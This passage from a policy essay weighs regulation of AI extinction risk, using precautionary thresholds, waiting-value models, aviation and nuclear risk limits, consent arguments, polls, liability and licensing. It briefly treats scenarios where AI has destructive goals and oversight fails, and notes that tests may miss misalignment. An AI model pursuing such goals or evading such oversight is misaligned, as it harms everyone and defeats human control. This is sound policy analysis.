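The usual fix is to count only realistic dangers, as Tokson does with the word "nontrivial." A government would ignore the portal to hell but count an AI disaster, then apply maximin to the dangers it had counted.

Such a threshold makes probabilities relevant again, but a government would only have to decide whether the risk is above the threshold, not whether it is 0.4% or 3%. If the threshold is 0.1%, even the skeptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% is just high enough. If it is 1%, the estimates from the concerned group and the AI experts are above it and the superforecasters' estimate is below it, so the government would again have to settle the dispute about the numbers. The precautionary principle doesn't determine which threshold is right.

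The threshold also has to apply to the dangers of regulating. Precaution clearly favors a rule if AI is a realistic threat to everyone without the rule and the rule itself is not such a threat. Protecting AI systems from theft passes this test easily. A long pause by one country may fail it, because the danger from rivals is also realistic.

Another way to be cautious is to use a range of probabilities and judge each policy by its worst *expected* result within the range. In the earlier example, safe AI adds 20 years. If the range is 0.12% to 20%, having no rule gives at worst an expected 48 years, which beats the ban's 40. A license that removed the danger but reduced the gain by half a year would give 59.5 years and beat both. This method keeps the benefits of AI in the comparison and doesn't require anyone to choose a single probability, but it gives great influence to whoever supplies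 the highest estimate. If the range went up to 40%, the ban would beat having no rule.

### What if a regulator overestimates the danger?

Exaggerating the risk does more harm under a threshold than under expected value. A slightly inflated estimate can cross the threshold and move a government from no rule to a ban, whereas under expected value it leads the government to value safety only slightly too highly.

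*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) studies this mistake and proposes a way to estimate AI risks that have no precedent. One team would write detailed stories of possible disasters, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one was and how much damage it would do. A US terrorism insurance program already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium across part of Atlanta.

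Carpenter and colleagues call a disaster a "red line event" if its expected harm is large enough to make a regulator prohibit or delay AI. In their model, one exaggerated story can raise the total estimate above that threshold if the writers and the underwriters are both too anxious. This is more likely in the early rounds because a story's contribution is divided by the number of rounds, so the same exaggeration counts ten times as much in the second round as in the twentieth.

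*Dark Speculation* proposes keeping the underwriters independent of the writers, so that they can read a frightening story skeptically and give it a low probability. But the model simply assumes that skeptical underwriters make smaller errors about larger calamities. Insurers usually improve their estimates by comparing them with actual claims, which is impossible for human extinction. *Dark Speculation* also warns that analysts who consider only past disasters will make the opposite error and underestimate how often new kinds occur.

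False alarms do less harm when a government can reverse its decision. If a regulator pauses a project for six months because of an exaggerated story, later estimates may correct the error and the project can continue. But the correction may come too late if the researchers have moved abroad or the legislature has passed a permanent ban.

### One AI system or all of them?

A precautionary threshold also depends on which decision it applies to. This problem came up in a debate about *AI Survival Stories*, in which the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI:

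- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable AI systems that have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the risk is the product of each safeguard's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. Disagreements about each probability compound, as they do in Tokson's three-step estimate.

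The model behind these figures covers a few thousand years and counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so the figures are not estimates of extinction by 2100. The list may also leave out some ways to survive, which would lower the risk. On the other hand, Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no idea how reliable the safeguards are should assign a higher probability to destruction than the model first suggests, because of how the safeguards relate to one another.

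The model supports the argument from caution mainly by shifting the burden of proof. People who dismiss the risk have to explain which safeguard will work and why. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on the other side, but the four safeguards at least give skeptics specific claims to defend.

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) doubts that the precautionary principle would lead governments to a ban. On her rough definition, a decision-maker should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of extinction, and developers release 50 AI systems, each of which adds a 0.1% risk. Each release is well below the threshold and has large benefits, so the principle gives no reason to stop it. But the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or almost 5%, so the principle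 forbids the 50 releases taken together. It doesn't determine whether governments should assess the releases separately or as a group. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider each decision separately, as they often have with climate change.

The problem is worse for what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls accumulative risk. Unlike a decisive risk, which is a sudden event caused by advanced AI, an accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some shock brings it down, even if no single AI system is dangerous. Vredenburgh compares this with a financial crisis. Banks can hold less and less cash for years without visible harm, because they can borrow from one another, but eventually they hold so little that one failure spreads to the rest.

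Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that this is a serious political problem, and add that a ban in Europe alone would achieve little if the US and China kept developing AI. But they think ideal decision-makers could avoid it. Each year of development makes AI harder to remove from society, so a decision to continue also raises the risk in later years, and that effect should count under the principle. The total risk will also pass the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

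Their reply works better for legislation than for decisions about single products. A legislature that writes a licensing law is making one decision about many systems, so it has good reason to consider their combined risk. It could limit the total and count each new system's risk against it, much as a country can cap its total pollution and divide the amount among factories. But to enforce such a limit, officials would need an estimate of the risk each system added, which would take more probabilities than a simple cost-benefit analysis of the whole law.

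### The value of waiting

A different argument for caution is that people can build a dangerous system later but can't undo extinction. If evidence about the danger will arrive soon, they can wait for it and then decide whether to build.

Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, that safe AI adds 20 years to the average of 40 that people have left, and that a delay takes half a year from each person's life if AI turns out to be safe. Launching now gives an expected 57 years. Delaying is worthwhile if there is at least about a one-in-four chance that it would reveal the danger in time for people to stop. Delaying would almost always be a mistake if it revealed nothing and nobody used the time to make AI safer. This is an ordinary expected-value calculation with no special rule for catastrophes, though it requires an estimate of how much people will learn.

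Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that grows faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If the disaster strikes, a sector that has adopted the new technology may be unable to switch back. A planner should adopt the technology in a sector only when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη · [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

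The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and the old technology, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if it is disastrous, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The part in brackets is the value a stuck sector loses, which is the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's output. The growth rates of the new and old technologies are gₙ and gₒ, and ρ is the discount rate.

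μ, the probability that the technology is disastrous, falls as time passes without a disaster. If μ starts at 10% and a disastrous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without one reduce μ to about 4%, and twenty reduce it to 1.5%. The planner therefore adopts the technology first in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and adds others as confidence grows. The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from the chance of irreversible damage.

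Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a society that expects enormous future gains loses little by waiting a short time for them. The second reason is weaker if only people alive today count, because the household in the model never dies, while a real person with ten years left may miss the gains altogether. The model also doesn't cover extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, after which some sectors can go back to the old technology.

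Their result also depends on people learning about the danger just by letting time pass. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI. Using it more widely then brings problems to light sooner. In his model, AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods and may also do damage d, and the second period counts for δ times as much as the first. If people can stop using AI once they see the damage, full adoption is best as long as the probability of damage is below

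(1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus sign.) Suppose the damage is five times the benefit and δ is 0.9. Without learning, AI would be worth using only if the probability of damage was below 20%. Learning from use raises that limit to 32%. But if adoption is irreversible, full adoption is best only when the probability is below about 12%, and at a probability of 20% the best choice is to adopt AI halfway.

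Gans's argument is persuasive for harms that people can notice and correct, such as misinformation. It does not extend easily to extinction, because no one would survive to learn from it. Wider use would help only if dangerous systems first failed in smaller ways, and accumulative risks might give no such warning. Vredenburgh suggests testing how well society would withstand shocks, as central banks test commercial banks. In another paper, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. That finding can't apply to extinction either, because no one would be left to enforce liability.

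In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that learns about a technology's danger both by expanding the technology and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the solution was a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

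The cap works because the company is more eager to expand than society is. If the company chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and society also benefits from its restraint. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company knows. This use of worst-case reasoning is more defensible than applying maximin to extinction itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prepare for the worst about the company's motives and private information, but their regulator still sets the cap using an initial probability that the technology is dangerous.

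Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause was, with hindsight, premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. Three years without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety, but only to the extent that the systems built in those years could have caused one. Since METR's reviewers attributed the low risk in July 2026 mainly to limited capabilities, this record is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

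## What risks of mass death do governments already refuse, and does consent matter?

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants also decide how much risk of disaster to allow, and several have set numerical limits. Some supporters of AI regulation argue that governments should apply the same standard to AI. Governments refuse to let a company fly an airliner or run a reactor unless a disaster is very unlikely. Extinction would be far worse than a crash or a meltdown, and many experts think extinction from AI is more likely than those limits allow. These supporters conclude that governments should stop companies from building the most dangerous AI until the companies can show a similarly low risk.

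The argument reached US politics in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Khanna (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, then called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". (Khanna's post credits the 10% estimate to the researcher who resigned, but it was Hubinger's.)

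### The official limits on a common scale

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators derived that number from a target for all aircraft system faults combined. These faults caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. Regulators aimed for less than one, then divided that target among an assumed 100 kinds of fatal failure.

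*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the history of the agency's safety targets for nuclear power. In 1983 the NRC decided that the chance of a large core melt should normally be less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Its final 1986 policy omitted this number, but NRC staff were still using it for core damage a decade later (NRC 1997). The 1986 policy proposed that a large release of radioactive material should be rarer than 1 in a million per reactor per year, and said that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of dying in an accident.

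The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets limits on each person's annual risk of death. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for most workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society". A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company may impose a risk only if it is as low as is reasonably practicable. Separately, HSE says an accident that kills 50 or more people at once should happen no more than once in 5,000 years at any one major industrial site.

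The table converts these limits to the chance per year and per century. The aviation rows assume an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year.

| What the limit covers | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker (UK) | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Fatal accident from any system failure on one airliner | 1 in 3,300 | 3% |
| Accident that kills at least 50 people at one industrial site (UK) | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
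| Death of a member of the public (UK) | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Core melt at one reactor (US) | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Fatal accident from one kind of failure on one airliner | 1 in 330,000 | 0.03% |
| Large radioactive release from one reactor (US) | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| Broadly acceptable risk of death for anyone (UK) | 1 in a million | 0.01% |

### Does AI exceed them?

Spreading each forecast of AI risk evenly over the period it covers puts the forecasts on the same scale. Growiec and Prettner give no period for LeCun's estimate, the lowest from a prominent AI researcher, so the table uses an assumed period of a century.

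| Estimate | Total | Per year | Compared with the UK limit for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Below 1 in a million | Less than a hundredth |
| Skeptical group | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 65,000 | About a sixth |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
| AI experts | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times |
| Concerned group | 20% by 2100 | 1 in 350 | 29 times |
| Hubinger | Over 10% in a decade | Over 1 in 100 | Over 100 times |

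The consistency argument is weaker than its supporters suggest when judged by each person's own risk of death. The AI experts' estimate exceeds the UK limit for the public, but the superforecasters' estimate is half that limit. HSE would still call that lower risk tolerable only if companies had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. The test in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, was stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, because a chemical company had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times what a measure was worth, with the highest multiple for risks close to the limit.

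But an individual's risk doesn't account for everyone dying together. The HSE guidance adjusts for the size of an accident by assuming that one that would kill ten times as many people should be ten times rarer. Extending that rule from 50 deaths to eight billion would give a limit for extinction of 1 in 800 billion a year, and even LeCun's figure could be 800,000 times that limit. This extrapolation is too extreme to rely on, since HSE derived its limit from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not even apply to burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

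Extinction is worse than a large radioactive release from one reactor, so the limit on its risk should be at least as strict, at 1 in a million a year or less. LeCun's estimate meets this limit. The skeptical group's estimate is about 15 times the limit, and the superforecasters' is about 50 times.

This comparison changes if we count every US reactor, because the NRC's figure is for one reactor, while the forecasts cover all AI development. The US has more than 90 reactors, so if each only just met the guideline, the chance of a large release somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction is half that. Still, most of the country would survive a large release, so it would be strange to allow a risk of extinction even half as high.

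### Numerical limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and coauthor of a standard AI textbook, has proposed a much stricter limit. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he reasoned that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". These figures imply a present risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

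Russell starts from a limit a thousand times stricter than the NRC's objective for a core melt. If we start from the NRC's 1 in 10,000 a year instead and keep his view that extinction should be 10 to 100 times rarer, the limit becomes 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk is still 5 to 50 times above that limit. So Russell's conclusion that AI is too dangerous holds on most forecasts, but the factor of 100,000 or more depends on both a high estimate of the risk and a limit that regulators have not set for reactors.

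Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level of extinction risk was probably zero. No policy could meet that standard, because even under a ban someone might build a dangerous system in secret. When the interviewer objected that governments don't demand zero risk from weapons, Russell agreed but said governments work extremely hard to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, while companies spread AI as quickly and widely as possible.

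A ceiling of 0.001% per century would be 1 in 10 million a year, ten times stricter than the NRC's guideline for a large release. Someone who accepted LeCun's estimate of "below 0.01%" could not tell whether AI met this ceiling, because the risk could be above or below 0.001%.

AI policy researchers have mostly discussed how to set such limits without choosing one for extinction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, and cites the aviation and UK nuclear figures as examples. It does not recommend using thresholds alone to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

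*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that AI companies generally use a different kind of limit, a capability threshold, which requires extra safeguards once a system can perform certain dangerous tasks. Testing for a capability is easier than estimating the probability of disaster, but the threshold doesn't show how much risk remains after the safeguards. Many companies also look at "marginal risk", the danger a system adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each company compares its new system with those its competitors have already released, every release can look safe while the total risk keeps rising.

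*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that these company policies never settle how much risk the public should have to accept. It contrasts them with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis. Starr thought that engineers could estimate a risk, but that deciding whether to accept it also required knowing the public's attitudes and values.

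### Is AI comparable with planes and reactors?

Aviation engineers can measure failure rates by testing parts until they break and studying decades of accidents, but estimates of extinction from AI are judgments that depend heavily on how a researcher asks the question. College graduates who answered in odds gave a median of 1 in 30 million, which would meet every limit in the first table. Comparing such an estimate with a measured failure rate may therefore tell a regulator more about the survey than about AI.

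But regulators restricted reactors before they had good data. According to the NRC, nobody could calculate the overall safety of the common type of reactor until 1975. Before then, US regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several independent layers of protection. The FAA still does something similar for evacuation equipment. It requires particular design features or reliability tests because so many things can lead to an evacuation that nobody can calculate the probability of a failure. Even where engineers can calculate a probability, the FAA generally does not accept the number alone as proof of safety.

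These precedents support regulating AI before anyone can measure the risk, but not the claim that AI fails a numerical test that planes and reactors pass. The numbers are also less binding than they look. The NRC does not license reactors on its safety goals alone, and HSE calls its figures guidelines and says they "rarely bite" because most industries do far better.

The benefits differ too. One of the NRC's goals is that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways to generate electricity. HSE points out that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year. If AI halved that, it would prevent 50 times as many deaths as the limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. But under HSE's framework,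 benefits can't normally justify a risk above the limit. HSE allows exceptions for "exceptional reasons", and a cure for most diseases might well be one.

Governments also accept some risks of mass death without any such limit, most clearly in nuclear deterrence. Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for the public, although not everyone would die in such a war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a depth-charge attack on a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Their agreement would have been enough on other submarines nearby, but the commander of the flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait. Governments have also funded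 research that makes dangerous viruses spread more easily, relying on expert review to keep it safe without setting a numerical ceiling on the chance of a pandemic.

An inconsistency between two practices doesn't show which one is right, though a critic can use these cases to argue that governments have no consistent standard for AI to violate. Hendrycks and colleagues tell the submarine story as a warning. Supporters of deterrence usually argue that giving up nuclear weapons while rivals keep theirs would be even more dangerous, not that a 5% chance of nuclear war is acceptable in itself. Opponents of strong AI regulation can make the same argument about rival countries, but it would justify the risk only if restraint would be more dangerous.

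### The complaint about consent

Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction the way a person can avoid a plane crash by not flying. Russell told the news agency AFP that it is "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He also asked Whitworth who had given anyone the right to risk human extinction "without asking us". On this view, a company that exposes eight billion people to a risk of death wrongs them even if they would gain on average.

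Two families of moral theory support the complaint. In rights-based theories, people have a right not to be killed, and many of these theories extend it to a right not to be exposed to serious danger. Under contractualism, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists find those rules by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, so small gains to many people don't add up to outweigh a grave loss to one person.

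Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections to a rule that lets companies risk their death. Some assess them before anyone knows what will happen, using each person's prospects. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, that people have 40 years left on average, and that safe AI would add 20 years for those who get the treatments. Someone who will get them can expect 57 years with AI and 40 without it. Someone too poor to get them can expect only 38 years with AI. The poor person would therefore lose two expected years if AI is allowed, while the other person would lose 17 if it is banned. A contractualist who compares prospects would reject the ban, even though some people would bear the risk and get nothing.

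Contractualism can still justify restricting companies. If a license removed the danger and delayed the benefits by half a year, both people would have better prospects with it than without it, and nobody could reasonably object. Contractualism and expected value would then support the same choice, and the decision would again depend on how much risk the license removes.

Other contractualists assess objections by what actually happens to people. If AI kills everyone, each person loses 40 years of life, which is more than the 20 years anyone loses by going without AI. Their approach therefore forbids even a tiny risk of that outcome.

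### Why not forbid driving?

The second approach would forbid too much. Every large road system will kill someone who would otherwise have lived for decades, and no single driver's convenience matters as much as that person's life. If only the worst possible outcome for an individual counted, nobody would be allowed to drive, fly a plane over a town or build a tall building. A right against every imposed risk would forbid the same activities, so any workable theory has to let people impose some risks on one another.

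One solution is to limit the right. HSE describes an "equity-based criterion", under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so no benefit to others can justify a risk above a set limit. Below the limit, regulators may weigh costs against benefits. HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is about Americans' risk of dying in a car accident (0.1% per decade), although drivers choose part of that risk themselves. With this limit, the dispute about consent becomes the earlier dispute about how large the risk is, because the AI experts' estimate is above the limit and the superforecasters' is not.

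Another solution is to ask whether people share the risks and benefits fairly. Most people endangered by cars also travel in them or buy goods delivered by road. Voters can change the speed limit, drivers carry insurance, and a victim's family can sue. With AI, a few companies create the danger, most of the people who face it have no say in what those companies do, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

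This is the best version of the argument from consent, because it explains why a risk from AI may be wrong even if an equal risk from traffic is not. It implies that developers owe people something in return for the risk and that someone who answers to the public should decide whether to allow it, but it doesn't imply that AI development must stop.

### Would shared benefits or a vote be enough?

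Nobody could be compensated after an extinction, so people would have to be paid beforehand. If a life is valued at $10 million, compensation for a 0.01% risk of death is $1,000 per person, or $8 trillion for eight billion people. Axios reports that investors might value Anthropic at $2 trillion, a quarter of that total. The total would be lower if we used the smaller amounts that people in poor countries can pay for safety, but 100 times higher if the risk were 1%.

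Companies could compensate people for the risk with longer lives instead of money. For someone with 40 years left, a 0.01% risk of immediate death is an expected loss of a day and a half, and a 1% risk is a loss of about five months. AI that cured even a few common diseases could give people more time than that, if everyone got the cures. A binding commitment to share them would therefore resolve much of the complaint about fairness. Without one, the companies' owners and the rich might get most of the gains, even though everyone would bear the risk.

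Even if the benefits of AI are shared, people can still object that nobody asked them to accept the risk. A surgeon who operates on a patient against their will wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. But requiring everyone's consent can't work, because one refusal would stop AI for everyone, including people dying of diseases it might cure, who haven't agreed to a delay either. Many rights-based theories treat killing someone as worse than failing to save them, which makes the objection to the risk stronger than the objection to the delay. However, a ban goes beyond failing to save people, because it stops others from trying to save them.

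When individual consent is impossible, democratic approval usually takes its place. A legislature can allow a reactor near a town even if some residents object. Congress's permission for AI development that risks extinction would carry more authority than a company's own decision, but Americans are only about 4% of the people who would die, and Congress can't consent for the rest. An international agreement would come closer, though many governments don't represent their citizens, and children can't vote anywhere. A majority also can't consent to just any risk on behalf of a minority, which is why limits such as HSE's apply even to popular projects.

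These defects make democratic approval incomplete, but the present arrangement has even less authority. Russell says that the heads of the main AI companies each want to slow down but can't alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them. If that is right, even the people who impose the risk don't regard it as their free choice. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't restrict people because of contested beliefs. A similar objection applies to companies, which impose a danger on the public because of their own contested belief that it is small enough.

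### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI is developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, one of five surveys compared by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of those surveyed, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

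That combination is hard to interpret. Some respondents may have said "likely" without believing it the way they believe prices will rise. Others may believe it but think politicians can do nothing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk mobilized them least, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential. People may therefore support AI regulation mainly for reasons unrelated to extinction.

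The wording of a poll question can also affect the answers. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that 64% of US adults wanted an "immediate pause" in its development until it is proven safe, and that 73% supported slow and heavily regulated development. The pause sounds attractive partly because the question doesn't mention the drawbacks. Respondents might answer differently if told that proof of safety could take decades or never come, and that a sick relative could miss a treatment in the meantime.

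None of these polls measured what level of extinction risk people would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. "Somewhat concerned" could describe someone who puts the risk at 0.1% or at 30%. A better survey would offer specific choices, such as AI now with a 1% risk or AI in five years with a 0.5% risk, and explain what people could gain or lose under each. Even then, answers given in a few minutes to an unfamiliar question would be weaker evidence than the verdict of a group that had spent several days hearing from both sides.

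The polls are evidence against any claim that AI companies have the public's tacit approval. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and using a chatbot doesn't amount to accepting a risk of extinction. But an opinion poll can't authorize a law, and people who find progress too fast may still disagree about whether to require a license, set a limit on risk or ban some systems. The polls also covered only Americans, so they don't measure what most of the people at risk would accept.

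## Which regulations would a modest risk justify?

An inexpensive rule needs only a tiny effect on the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, while a long pause or a ban needs a large one. For Americans alive today, the smallest worthwhile cut in the risk is

reduction needed = cost ÷ (population × VSL).

Valuing each of 340 million American lives at $10 million makes the denominator $3.4 quadrillion. The table uses a US GDP of $31 trillion a year. The calculation leaves out people in other countries, and it is only illustrative because nobody knows whether the value of a statistical life is right for extinction.

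| Cost to the US | Total | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| A small program | $10 billion | 0.0003 percentage points |
| A large program | $100 billion | 0.003 |
| 1% of GDP a year for ten years | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 |
| 5% of GDP a year for ten years | $15.5 trillion | 0.46 |

The skeptical forecasters, who estimate the total risk at 0.12%, should support the small program if it removes 1/400 of that risk. The superforecasters, who estimate the total risk at 0.38%, should reject any rule that costs 5% of GDP for a decade, because it would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.38 percentage points to be justified.

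Rules that slow AI down also delay its benefits. If safe AI would add 20 years to the average life, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.25 percentage points. A license that costs $100 billion and delays AI by a month would then need to cut the risk by about 0.024 points. Most of that cut, 0.021 points, is needed to make up for the delay, and the other 0.003 makes up for the money.

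### Disclosure, incident reports and outside tests

Few companies would have to comply with these rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that proposes rules for the most advanced AI systems, counts five to ten US firms that build such systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop. If ten firms each spent $100 million a year on reports and tests, they would spend $10 billion over a decade. The rules would be worth that cost if they had at least a 1-in-340,000 chance of preventing extinction.

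Disclosure lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the information. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that companies reveal how far AI has automated their own research. Outside experts could then project the trend, and governments could respond earlier. Nobody has measured how much this would reduce the risk of extinction, but it would need only a 1 in 340,000 chance of preventing extinction to be justified.

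Incident reports could reveal dangerous failures while they are still small, if companies know what to report. In 2022, the US passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Outside tests can find a danger that a company has missed or has a reason to ignore. The Institute for Security and Technology examines a plan that would require a US government center, CAISI, to test advanced systems before release. The center could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so the plan would restrain companies only to the extent that the center had the staff and tools to finish its tests on time. Even if it had enough staff, tests for misalignment may fail to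 detect it, as METR's reviewers warned.

### Liability

Liability makes developers pay for the harm their AI causes, which gives them a reason to take care even if they don't need a regulator's approval. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that developers need such a reason because the danger of a shared catastrophe does not discourage them from racing.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy an AI system worth V. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. If it is safe, the player who came second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

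first: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

second: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)·D, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect a player's choice between coming first and second. Each player prefers to come first when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)·π).

Suppose the system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, I is 1, D is 100, and the winner takes everything. A player then deploys once V exceeds 1.05, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 6.3. Between those values, both players deploy despite an expected loss. If D is 1,000, they still deploy once V exceeds 1.05, but the break-even value rises to about 54.

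A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 95% and its rival's at 94%, the extra percentage point of safety is worth 1 when D is 100, which is enough to offset the whole cost of deployment. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies justify their haste this way.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys immediately. If both might wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

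Tan proposes two remedies, liability and sharing the prize. Liability falls only on the player who deployed, so it doesn't cancel out, and it stops the harmful race when it reaches 2D, the total loss to both players. Sharing the prize stops the race by making losing less painful. In the numerical example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the prize.

A company can't be held fully liable for extinction. If a company worth $2 trillion took a 1% risk of killing everyone, its expected payment would be at most $20 billion, while the expected loss, at $10 million per life, would be $800 trillion. Tan replies that developers can't tell in advance whether a misaligned system will cause a small disaster or a fatal one, so fear of paying for small disasters leads them to guard against both. This argument is reasonable where the same precautions prevent both, but a company could also become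 very good at avoiding lawsuits without becoming much better at avoiding extinction.

### Licenses and risk ceilings

A license lets a regulator refuse a system before it does harm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes rules that depend on how much computing power a developer uses, including risk assessments, approval in advance and checks before release. The regulator also needs a standard for deciding which systems to refuse. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, suggested one in its August 2026 proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and no company could exceed a ceiling of, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

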